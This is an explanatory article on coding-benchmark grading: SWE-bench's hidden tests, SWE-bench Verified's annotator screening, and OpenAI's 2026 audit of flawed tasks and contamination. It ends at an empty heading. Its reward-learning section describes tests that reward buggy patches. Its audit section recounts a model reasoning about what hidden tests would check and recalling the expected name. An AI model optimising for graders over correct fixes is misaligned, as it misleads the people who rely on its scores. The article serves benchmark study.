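# How coding benchmarks have been repaired after SWE-bench's weak tests, and what carries over to training

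## How hidden tests grade a coding task and how the grading goes wrong

The benchmark SWE-bench measures how well language models can fix problems in existing software. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago published it in October 2023, and many later coding benchmarks and large collections of training tasks follow its format. Each task consists of a real open-source program and a description of something wrong with it. The model edits the code, and tests that the model never sees decide whether the edit counts as a solution. Grading is cheap and repeatable because no person reads the edit, but the score depends on the quality of the tests, which programmers wrote for a different purpose. Some of them fail correct edits and others pass wrong ones. Since 2024 several groups have tried to repair the tests, the descriptions or the choice of tasks.

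### From a pull request to a task

The coding tasks come from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. A project's code and its history form a repository. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, a short written report. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers merge into the code if they accept it. Careful developers also include tests in the pull request, which are small programs that run the changed code and check the results.

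Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files, which left 11,407. They split each pull request by file path. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the reference fix, or gold patch (a patch is a file that lists changes to code). The problem statement is the text of the issue plus any comments made before the pull request's first commit, since later comments might give the solution away. The model receives this statement and the repository as it stood before the change.

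Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests twice, once on the old code and once with the reference fix applied. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check whether the issue is fixed. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that behaviour that already worked still does. They dropped every candidate that would not install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so usually a single test is the only check on whether the model has fixed the problem.

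Grading repeats the second run with the model's patch in place of the reference fix. The model gets full credit if every test of both kinds passes and none otherwise. The tests come only from the files the pull request touched, so a patch can break a distant part of the program and still pass. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) runs the project's whole test suite instead, partly to catch such side effects.

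### What the admission check establishes

The standard check for admitting tasks of this kind is to run the hidden tests twice, confirming that they fail before the reference fix and pass after it. This tries only two patches, the empty one and the reference fix, while a model may write many others. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) points out that the check shows a pass is possible, but not whether every correct fix passes or every incorrect one fails.

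The admission check would accept even absurdly strict or lenient tests. A test that compared the model's patch with the reference fix letter by letter would pass the check, then reject every other correct fix. The check would also admit a test that only looked for a new function with a certain name, even though an empty function would satisfy it. Real tests are better than these, but the check doesn't measure how much better.

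Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose first run produced Python's errors for a missing name, because a test that calls a function introduced by the reference fix will fail any model that gives the function another name. The filter missed some of these tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. Tests can also depend on other arbitrary details. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a parameter called `copy` had no effect and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test requires the library to warn, in specific words, that the parameter is deprecated, so a model that made the parameter work would fail. The developers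 chose those words while discussing the pull request, which the model cannot read.

The developers are not at fault for this. They wrote their tests to check one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* observed in July 2026. They had no reason to make those tests fair to every other solution.

Faulty grading occurs outside SWE-bench too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild defunct software, also calibrated its graders by running a reference program through them, yet it lists 28 defects in those graders. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. These counts probably understate the share of defects that accept incorrect work, because people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure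 than a pass.

### Names for the errors

Take an invented issue: a library's function for reading dates accepts 30 February.

A *wrong rejection* occurs when a correct patch fails the tests. For example, a model's patch might make a function raise an error with the message "invalid day" and fail because the test requires the message "day out of range".

A *wrong acceptance* occurs when the tests pass an incorrect or incomplete patch. For example, a patch meant to reject impossible dates might reject only 30 February. If the test tries only that date, the patch passes even though it still accepts 31 April.

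A task is *underspecified* when its statement and repository leave out something that the tests require. For example, the statement might not specify whether a function should raise an error or return an empty value, even though only raising an error passes the tests.

*Contamination* is a model's exposure to a benchmark's problems or solutions during training. A model trained on the library's next release passes the hidden test by reproducing the memorized phrase "day out of range".

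Zhang and colleagues count a patch as correct if it resolves the problem as the statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. They also allow tests to require details that a model could infer from the repository, such as a naming convention. A test is *overly strict* if it requires a detail that is neither in the statement nor inferable from the repository. Overly strict tests and underspecified statements are often the same mismatch. For example, adding the words "day out of range" to the issue would make the strict test fair. A curator can therefore loosen the test, complete the statement or drop the task.

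In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI sorted flawed tasks into four groups: overly strict tests, underspecified statements, low-coverage tests and misleading statements. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested behaviour and so let incomplete fixes pass. Misleading statements point the model towards behaviour that the tests do not accept.

Contamination is the one fault that can hide the others. OpenAI compares it to students seeing an exam's questions and answers beforehand. The company found evidence that models that had seen the tasks in training were more likely to solve them, because they had the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. A model that hasn't seen a flawed task can therefore fail it while a contaminated model passes.

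The literature mostly uses other terms for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and one of them, "false positive", has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues call a wrong acceptance a false positive and a wrong rejection a false negative, which is natural when a test is judging a patch. But people who screen benchmarks are judging tasks, and for them a "positive" is a flawed task, so a false positive is a sound task flagged as flawed. OpenAI used the term this way in 2024 when it wrote that its human screening led to a "higher false-positive rate in removing samples", meaning that reviewers had thrown out sound tasks. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) also uses it this way in describing a system that looks for wrong reference answers in benchmarks for database queries. A wrong acceptance inflates a model's score, whereas discarding a sound task only makes the benchmark smaller, or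 perhaps less varied. Here, "wrong acceptance" and "wrong rejection" always refer to patches, and a screening error means discarding a sound task or missing a flawed one.

### What the errors do to a score

Suppose a model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and the tests reject 20% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones. Then 48 of the 60 correct patches pass, along with 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so the model's score is 52.

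In symbols, let *p* be the share of tasks that the model truly solves, *r* the rate of wrong rejection and *a* the rate of wrong acceptance. Then

score = (1 − *r*) × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*).

Epidemiologists use the same relation to estimate the share of people who have a disease from the share who test positive. Someone who knew both error rates could use it here to calculate the share of correct solutions from the pass rate: (0.52 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.60.

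The two errors partly cancel, so 52 looks fairly close to 60, but the distortion depends on how strong the model is. At these rates, a perfect model would score 80 and a model that solved nothing would score 10. A true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 7. The score is too high for models with a true rate below one in three and too low for those above it. As models improve past that point, the same tests will go from overstating their performance to understating it.

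That assumes every model has the same error rates, which isn't guaranteed. Call the model above A, and let B be a model that truly solves only 50 tasks. B has seen some of the projects in training and tends to reproduce the names and messages that the tests require, so the tests reject only 10% of its correct patches, and 45 pass. B also tends to fix only the reported case, so the tests accept 14% of its 50 wrong patches, and 7 pass. B scores 45 + 7 = 52 and ties with A, which truly solves ten more tasks. If B truly solved 55 tasks, it would score about 56 and rank first.

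Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the reference answers are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. They calculate that with so many errors, the leaderboard can't reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20. BIRD compares a query's result with a stored answer instead of running software tests, so the 37% figure doesn't apply to SWE-bench, but grading errors can make rankings unreliable there for the same reason.

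Running the model more often does not help much either. The formula assumes errors are random, but a test that requires a message the task doesn't state will reject nearly every correct patch for that task, however many times the model tries.

### The same tests as rewards

In reinforcement learning, the test result is the reward. The model attempts a task several times, the tests grade each attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the passing ones more likely. A grading error that would only make a leaderboard score wrong therefore changes the model itself, because training counts against correct fixes that the tests reject and rewards bugs that they accept. Other kinds of training can do without tests. Jimenez and colleagues also trained their own models to imitate reference fixes, using 19,000 pull requests that they collected without requiring them to include tests.

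*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear, whereas analyses of noisy rewards usually assume errors that are symmetric or vary from one attempt to the next. Zhang trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on short Python exercises, once with the original tests as the reward and once with a far larger set of extra tests. The original tests rewarded programs with real bugs. Replacing them removed the inflation from the measured results but made a model of this size only slightly more capable. In training on whole repositories, how much these errors matter depends on which flawed tasks the algorithm learns from.

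Hundreds of tasks are enough for a benchmark because it only has to tell models apart. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and the public part of its successor, SWE-bench Pro, has 731. On 500 tasks, a score of 52% has a sampling error of about 2 points, and each further task takes computing time at every evaluation and human time to check. Training needs far more tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task once all its attempts pass, and a small collection covers few kinds of problem. Badertdinov and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs large numbers of tasks with stable rewards, and that manual verification keeps carefully checked collections small.

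*SWE-TRACE* (2026) counts 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, more than 8,000 in R2E-Gym and 50,000 in SWE-smith, all open training sets. SWE-rebench V2 has 32,079 tasks, plus over 120,000 more released with installation instructions but no ready-built environments. Model developers work at a similar or larger scale. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 environments built from real issues, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100,000. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 tasks made by planting bugs in working code. The Qwen Team applies the same admission check, keeping a planted bug only if existing tests fail with it and pass once it is removed.

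For SWE-bench Verified, three developers read each of 1,699 tasks, which made about 5,100 readings. Reviewing other collections the same way would take about 96,000 readings for the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 and 2.4 million for the Qwen Team's collection.

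## SWE-bench Verified: how 93 developers screened the tasks

OpenAI organised those 5,100 readings in 2024 because it wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety work. Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, OpenAI measures how well its models do software work on their own. A benchmark that fails correct patches makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI had already found tasks that seemed hard or impossible to solve, and it blamed overly strict tests, underspecified problem statements and software environments in which tests failed regardless of the patch.

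OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers addressed the problems with the environments by writing a new grading program that runs each task in a Docker container, a sealed package holding the project and the software it depends on. Some problems remained, and *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the research group Epoch AI, covers only the 484 tasks that the group has validated on its own machines. To check the statements and the tests, people had to read the tasks. Their review produced SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024.

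### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully themselves, then used their answers to test prospective annotators, who received detailed feedback and had to pass before taking part. The 93 who took part were software developers with Python experience. They did not necessarily know the 12 projects beforehand, but they had time to learn each codebase. They screened 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench, with three annotators working separately on each task.

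The form they filled in, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, begins with the problem statement. Annotators had to imagine themselves as an experienced engineer who has the code and the issue but cannot ask anyone for clarification. They were not to follow external links or read the discussion under the issue, since the model is given neither. They then looked at the reference fix and the new tests and judged whether "all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests". They had to look out for function names, variable names and error messages that the reference fix introduced and the issue did not mention. They rated both the problem statement and the tests on a scale from 0 to 3 and explained each rating in at least 100 characters.

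| Label | Problem statement | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "well-specified and it is clear what is required" | "perfectly cover all possible solutions" |
| 1 | "some blanks to fill in", but a sensible reading exists | "some unusual solutions may be missed" |
| 2 | "vague and there is room for ambiguity" | "some perfectly reasonable solutions may be missed" |
| 3 | "almost impossible to understand what you are being asked to do" | "too narrow/broad", or checking something other than the issue |

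In the wording about tests, to "cover" a solution means to accept it, and a "missed" solution is a correct one that the tests would reject.

In the last part of the form, annotators estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix, noted any other major problems with the task, and rated their own confidence.

OpenAI then kept the most severe of the three labels on each scale. It removed a task if either label was 2 or 3, or if anyone had reported another major problem, so one annotator's objection was enough. About 540 tasks remained. To cut these to 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those expected to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

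The form uses the scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` parameter as its example of both a 2 for the statement and a 3 for the tests. An engineer who read the report might make the parameter work, or might decide that the behaviour was intended and correct the documentation. The project's developers instead kept the unused parameter for a while and warned anyone who used it. To pass, a model must both choose this plan and match the developers' wording of the warning, which states that the parameter is unused, that it has been deprecated since version 0.22 and that backward compatibility will end in 0.24. Under OpenAI's rule, either score would have been enough to remove the task.

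### What the annotators removed

The annotators flagged 38.3% of the 1,699 tasks for flaws in the problem statement and 61.1% for flaws in the tests. Filtering out tasks with these or other reported problems removed 68.3% of the total.

The first two figures add up to 99.4%, so at least 31.1% of all tasks must have had both flags. That is at least four in five of the tasks with a flagged statement. In the scikit-learn task, for example, the statement leaves a choice open, but the tests accept only one answer. At least 22.8% of all tasks had flagged tests but no flag on the statement. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study that reuses the annotators' labels, describes a task from the web framework Django that asks engineers to deprecate a template filter called `length_is`. The request is hard to misunderstand, but the annotators rejected the tests because they require the warning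 to use the developers' exact words.

OpenAI tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on the new benchmark. A model needs a scaffold, a program that shows it the code and carries out its edits. With Agentless, the open-source scaffold that gave the best result, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 16% of the original SWE-bench. Such figures depend a good deal on the scaffold. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, put the same model at 23% with another scaffold, SWE-agent.

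The screening left a larger share of easy tasks, but that shift can't explain much of the doubling in GPT-4o's score by itself. Tasks estimated to take under an hour made up 77.8% of the original sample and 91% of the final 500. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, this change would have raised its score from 16% to less than 19%, though a further shift among the shorter tasks could add something. OpenAI checked more directly by grouping the tasks by estimated time and averaging the scores of several scaffolds within each group. The averages rose within the groups, most clearly in the two shortest, which contain most of the tasks. OpenAI saw no such rise in SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset of 300 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues had chosen for being more self-contained. It concluded that the annotators had removed impossible tasks from every group, rather than only removing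 hard ones.

That is plausible for tasks like the scikit-learn one, but we can't tell from the time bands whether it is true of the rest. Under the form's instructions, annotators estimated the time for a vague issue as if someone had already clarified it. So a task that was hard only because the user's request was unclear counted as a quick fix. Removing it would raise the score in its band even if a good engineer could have worked out what the user wanted.

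GPT-4o's results suggest that many of the discarded tasks could be solved. The surviving tasks were 31.7% of the sample, and a 33.2% success rate on them accounts for 10.5 points of GPT-4o's original 16% score. The other 5.5 points must come from the tasks that the annotators removed, of which GPT-4o passed about 8%. This estimate is rough because it relies on single runs and treats the final 500 tasks as typical of the survivors. GPT-4o may also have passed some of the removed tasks from memory or because their tests were lenient.

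### One objection in three

Keeping the worst of three labels helps catch problems that one or two annotators miss, but it also discards more sound tasks. Suppose each annotator wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others. A sound task then survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the screen discards 27.1% of sound tasks. Requiring at least two flags out of three would discard only 2.8%.

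The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI accepted the loss. If each annotator independently misses 30% of flawed tasks, only 2.7% get past all three, whereas 21.6% would get past a majority vote. OpenAI also had 1,699 tasks to choose from and needed only a few hundred it could trust.

The annotators often disagreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* identifies the tasks on which all three gave the same verdict. At least one annotator flagged the problem statement in about 650 tasks, but all three did so in only 61. For the tests, the figures were about 1,040 and 321. So for most of the flagged tasks, at least one annotator saw no serious fault. A flag can still be right when the other two annotators disagree, because they may have missed an unstated name in a test file.

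*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measures the disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and treats 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. OpenAI's annotators reached 0.41 on the tests and 0.24 on the statements (0.21 elsewhere in the paper). Better annotators might not have helped much. Oliva and six other researchers applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from the training set SWE-Gym, after a week of practice and with regular meetings to settle disputes. Their weekly agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 on statements and from about zero to 0.39 on tests. Their agreement on tests was highest in a week dominated by a project they had already discussed at length, and lowest when they reached one they did not know well. Judging whether a test is fair seems to require knowing the project's conventions, which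 most of OpenAI's annotators had to learn as they worked.

Three annotators read each task and still missed some problems. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* re-examined the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three had accepted and dropped 148, mostly because the tests expected an exact error message that the problem statement did not give. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from those 660, so the benchmark probably contains many of the 148. OpenAI itself reported in 2026 that overly strict tests remained.

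The calculation assumes that annotators' errors are independent, so it leaves out such shared blind spots. The form may have encouraged one by asking annotators to read the original pull request before they judged the issue. Someone who has just seen the solution can easily find the issue clearer than it is.

Other teams have combined the labels differently. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark in seven other programming languages, followed OpenAI's guidelines but had two annotators compare their answers and agree on one label. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, or 66%, while OpenAI kept 32%. The tasks and exact thresholds also differed, so the rule for combining labels explains only some of the gap.

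### Why weak tests stayed in

On OpenAI's form, the question about tests is headed "False Negatives" and covers correct patches that would fail. The form has no matching question about wrong patches that would pass. The closest it comes is the word "broad" in the description of label 3. OpenAI did intend annotators to report tests that a model could easily game, but they were supposed to do so under a yes-or-no question about other major problems, which was followed by an optional text box. Nothing on the form indicates that weak tests belong there.

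This is because OpenAI wanted to stop SWE-bench from understating what models could do, whereas accepting wrong solutions overstates it.

The question is also somewhat biased towards weak tests. A test that let every patch through would get a 0, because all reasonable solutions would pass. A thorough test checks more details, and a correct patch might differ from the reference fix in any of them. The tests that all three annotators accepted were shorter, averaging 23 changed lines against 52 for those that all three rejected, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. Part of that difference must come from the size of the fixes, since larger fixes usually come with more tests.

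OpenAI's example of a good task has this weakness. A user of SymPy, an algebra library, reported that a function called `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The pull request added one line to the tests to check that `kernS` handles this expression. The annotator gave it a 0 and explained that the test addressed exactly the case in the issue. That correctly answers the question on the form, but a patch that handled only this expression and still crashed on similar ones would pass.

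Weak tests are hard to find by reading, so a better question would have helped only to a limited extent. An annotator can spot an overly strict test by comparing two texts on the screen and noticing that a name in one is missing from the other, but spotting a weak test requires inventing plausible wrong patches and working out which would pass. The procedure did not include running any such patches. The form also showed only the tests from the pull request, so an annotator could not easily tell whether a patch might break a feature that other test files check. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) later examined passing patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified, and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that an average of 7.8% of them were incorrect.

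### Short fixes in well-known projects

OpenAI's preference for long tasks had little effect because few of them remained after screening. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were estimated to take more than an hour, and SWE-bench Verified contains 45 of them. If no other long tasks passed the screening, the annotators removed 88% of the long tasks and 63% of the short ones. The final selection could leave out only about 40 short tasks.

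Long tasks fared worse because they involve bigger changes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that the reference fix averages 78 lines in tasks where all three annotators rejected the tests and 14 lines where all three accepted them. A large fix introduces more names, messages and decisions that the issue didn't specify, so its tests can wrongly require more of them. The tasks that remain are small. Brand and Denain count an average of 5 changed lines in the 39% of tasks rated at under 15 minutes, and 14 lines in the 52% rated at between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three tasks were estimated to take more than four hours. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests.

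The time estimates are doubtful. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR had engineers fix four tasks labeled "under 15 minutes", which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks labeled one to four hours took between two and three hours, as predicted. Six tasks are too few to correct the labels, and the engineers may have known the code less well than the developers were asked to assume when making their estimates. Still, "under 15 minutes" probably describes the size of the edit better than the time a newcomer would need to make it.

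Some issues also contain the solution. *Agentless* (2024), the paper that introduced the scaffold, classified the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite by hand and found that 4.3% of the issues contained the exact reference fix and another 9.7% described every step towards it. In 5.0%, the issue proposed a different solution from the one the developers adopted. OpenAI's form had no question about whether an issue included a solution. Brand and Denain don't consider including one a flaw, because people who report bugs in open-source projects often suggest a fix, and many projects ask them to.

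They are more concerned about how familiar the material is. Django alone supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks, five projects supply more than 80%, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, which came from public repositories, and that other evaluations should supplement the benchmark. The annotators could do nothing about contamination, because it depends on a model's training data and can't be detected from the task itself.

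## The 2026 re-examination of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It had also noticed one of its models passing tests that should have been nearly impossible. In February it published an audit of the tasks that models often failed, along with a search for memorised answers, and advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

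### What the engineers found in 138 tasks

OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks (27.6% of the 500) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, twice as many as in 2024, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The engineers probably also had better evidence than in 2024. In Latent Space's podcast interview from the same day, *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, the OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins said she believed they could compare the models' failed solutions with the tests. She said this makes a faulty test much easier to find than thinking about the task in the abstract.

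The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too strict, enforcing details of the developers' own solution. OpenAI calls these tests "narrow". In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked behaviour not specified in the problem statement, and OpenAI calls these "wide". Both kinds reject correct patches. The other 7 tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

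The re-examination's example of a narrow test is the `get_annotation` task from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for the diagrams to show them. The developers wrote a helper function for this called `get_annotation` and imported it by name in a test file. Python stops loading a file when an import fails, so a model that makes pyreverse display every type hint correctly still fails every test in that file if its code has no function with that name.

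The wide test comes from SymPy, the algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user pointed out that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` misses the answer 0, which is correct because 17 × 17 and 0 to the fifth power both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17. Adding the missing answer takes one extra check.

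The developers' pull request resolved the missing zero and two other issues, and extended the function to composite moduli, meaning values of *p* that are not prime. Composite moduli take more work because a number can have more roots. Modulo a prime, a number has at most two square roots, but modulo 15 the number 1 has four: 1, 4, 11 and 14. A programmer would usually solve the equation for each prime factor separately and then combine the answers. The problem statement contains only the report about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI often saw models fix the reported bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

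### Why 16% is a minimum

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If the engineers judged them correctly, the true share is at least that high, and it could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have overly strict tests that o3 passed by choosing the same name as the developers or by recalling it from its training data.

Weak tests are even less likely to turn up in a sample of frequently failed tasks, because a test that accepts wrong patches makes its task look solved. Finding such tests requires examining patches that passed. METR (2026) did this and found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of them, though maintainers can also reject a patch that works.

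Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's problem statement and tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted a task as flawed only if both answers were no, as they were for 117 tasks (23%). One of these tasks is to stop a Django date-entry widget from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The tests require the widget to return the exact text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the problem statement.

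Aggarwal and Hu had first tried the two models on tasks of known quality. Together the models flagged 89% of the overly strict tests and 4% of the fair ones. Correcting the 23% for those error rates, as one would correct a benchmark score, gives about 22%. But the known cases were fairly clear. For instance, three annotators had approved the fair tasks, and nearly all leading submissions had solved them. The models probably make more mistakes on borderline tasks.

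A second experiment gives some support to the flags. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-scoring public submissions. Under the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these may be wrong patches that the looser tests failed to catch. When the researchers forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests also passed. The higher rate on flagged tasks still suggests that many of their original tests had been rejecting correct patches.

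### Why Epoch AI's estimate was lower

In June 2025, eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They were confident because the projects' maintainers had merged every reference fix and three annotators had screened every task. Neither is strong evidence that the tests weren't too strict. A maintainer can merge a fix without asking whether its tests would accept a different correct fix. The annotators did check for this, but they missed many cases.

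Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. At that rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved raised the total to 10%. The calculation assumes that the remaining tasks had no flaws.

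Brand and Denain's upper estimate, that 10% of the benchmark is flawed, amounts to 50 tasks. At the 35% flaw rate they found in their sample, those 50 would come from a pool of roughly 140 tasks, about as many as the 138 in OpenAI's audit. The estimates therefore differ mainly because OpenAI found flaws in 59% of the tasks it examined. Chance explains some of this gap, but Brand and Denain's 14 flawed tasks out of 40 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%, which is still below OpenAI's figure.

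A lenient standard doesn't explain it either, because Brand and Denain were deliberately strict to get an upper bound. They rejected one task because its issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, an extension many programmers would have made unprompted. They thought a looser standard might bring the overall rate closer to 5%.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI examined the tasks more closely. A failed patch shows reviewers which line of the test matters. As in the 2024 screening, having more reviewers per task means fewer missed flaws but more mistaken objections, which is presumably why OpenAI had another team recheck the objections. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page but still gives the 5–10% estimate there and continues to publish scores.

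### Questioning models about the answers

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, problem statement, reference fix and hidden tests. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 tried to elicit signs that the model had seen the task in training, adapting to its replies. It could rewrite the model's system prompt, change the questions, or write the start of an answer for the model to continue.

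After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5's own questions might have given the answer away, so a second judge checked the "strong" cases for leaked hints. OpenAI staff then read the examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced parts of a fix or a problem statement for some tasks. The clearest example is Gemini's, from a task in which Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The pattern for valid names ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The developers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end. Given only the task's code, Gemini reproduced the old pattern, the new one and the line numbers of the change.

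GPT-5.2 received a task code and part of an issue's title. It reproduced the two lines that Django's developers had added to a login function to avoid a pointless database query when the username or password is missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference fix, but the model put the lines too early in the function. They come before the code that fetches the login name on sites that store it under another field, such as an email address, so the function could reject valid users on those sites.

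Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code that the fix deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before anyone wrote the fix, and GPT-5's question had described the change. The answer therefore shows that the model knew Astropy's code well, but it is weaker evidence that the model had seen the fix.

A model that can recite a fix when questioned may also not rely on it when solving the task. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) had a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, solve each of these three tasks in five separate sessions. On both Django tasks, it wrote the same patch all five times, within about six seconds and without any analysis. The patches passed the tests even though the model had not seen the repository. On the Astropy task, it worked through the problem and wrote a different patch each time. Three tasks are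 too few to generalise from, and very short fixes leave little room for variety, but the Astropy result fits the weaker reading of Claude's answer to GPT-5.

OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, so its examples show that contamination exists but not how common it is. A model that reveals nothing about a task in 15 turns may still have seen it and may still benefit from that. The examples also can't be used to rank the three companies, because OpenAI chose models that answer without extended reasoning and acknowledged that these models probably differ in ability.

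Above all, the questioning can't measure how many points memorization adds to a score. That would require comparing a model's results on tasks it has memorized with its results on equally difficult tasks it hasn't. OpenAI wrote that it had evidence of models doing better on tasks they had seen, but the evidence it described in detail concerns tasks with unfair tests.

### How strict tests reward memory

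GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen over the preceding six months.

One of the 31 concerns Django's formsets, which let a web page display several forms at once. In version 4.1, the developers added an option called `edit_only` that lets users edit existing records without creating new ones. The tests use that name, but the problem statement doesn't explicitly require it. OpenAI could read GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task, which mentioned that an `edit_only` parameter had appeared in Django "around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code it was given might date from just before then. The model decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

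If the tests had accepted any sensible name, this memory would have helped much less, because a good model could have designed the option on its own. As models solve nearly all the fair tasks, more of the difference between their scores comes from the unfair ones. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Latent Space that the benchmark was starting to measure how well an agent guesses the name of a function.

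GPT-5.2 could pass without having trained on SWE-bench. According to OpenAI, it learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes, ordinary documentation that may be included in any public code dataset. Benchmark publishers often add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it, but Glaese pointed out that the original code on GitHub has none. Even if a developer removed every copy of SWE-bench, the release notes could remain in the training data.

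OpenAI published GPT-5.2's reasoning for only this one of the 31 tasks, and the model may have passed some of the others by guessing well, since models learn the habits programmers follow when naming things. Aggarwal and Hu describe four tasks that their judges flagged for unstated requirements but that nearly all the leading submissions solved. They take this as a sign that models generally make the choices the tests expect. A pass doesn't reveal whether a model guessed luckily, followed convention or remembered the fix.

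Later scores make it harder to believe that all 82 flawed tasks are close to impossible. If models could pass those tasks only by remembering the solutions, a model that remembered none of them could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Watkins thought it quite possible that models had already reached that ceiling. Two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. A model with that score fails only about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least 51 of the 82. A Hacker News commenter noticed the conflict and asked whether the audit was unrepresentative or the score suspect. Memory may account for many of those passes, but some of the tests were probably easier to satisfy than OpenAI's engineers thought.

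### The case for continuing to use it

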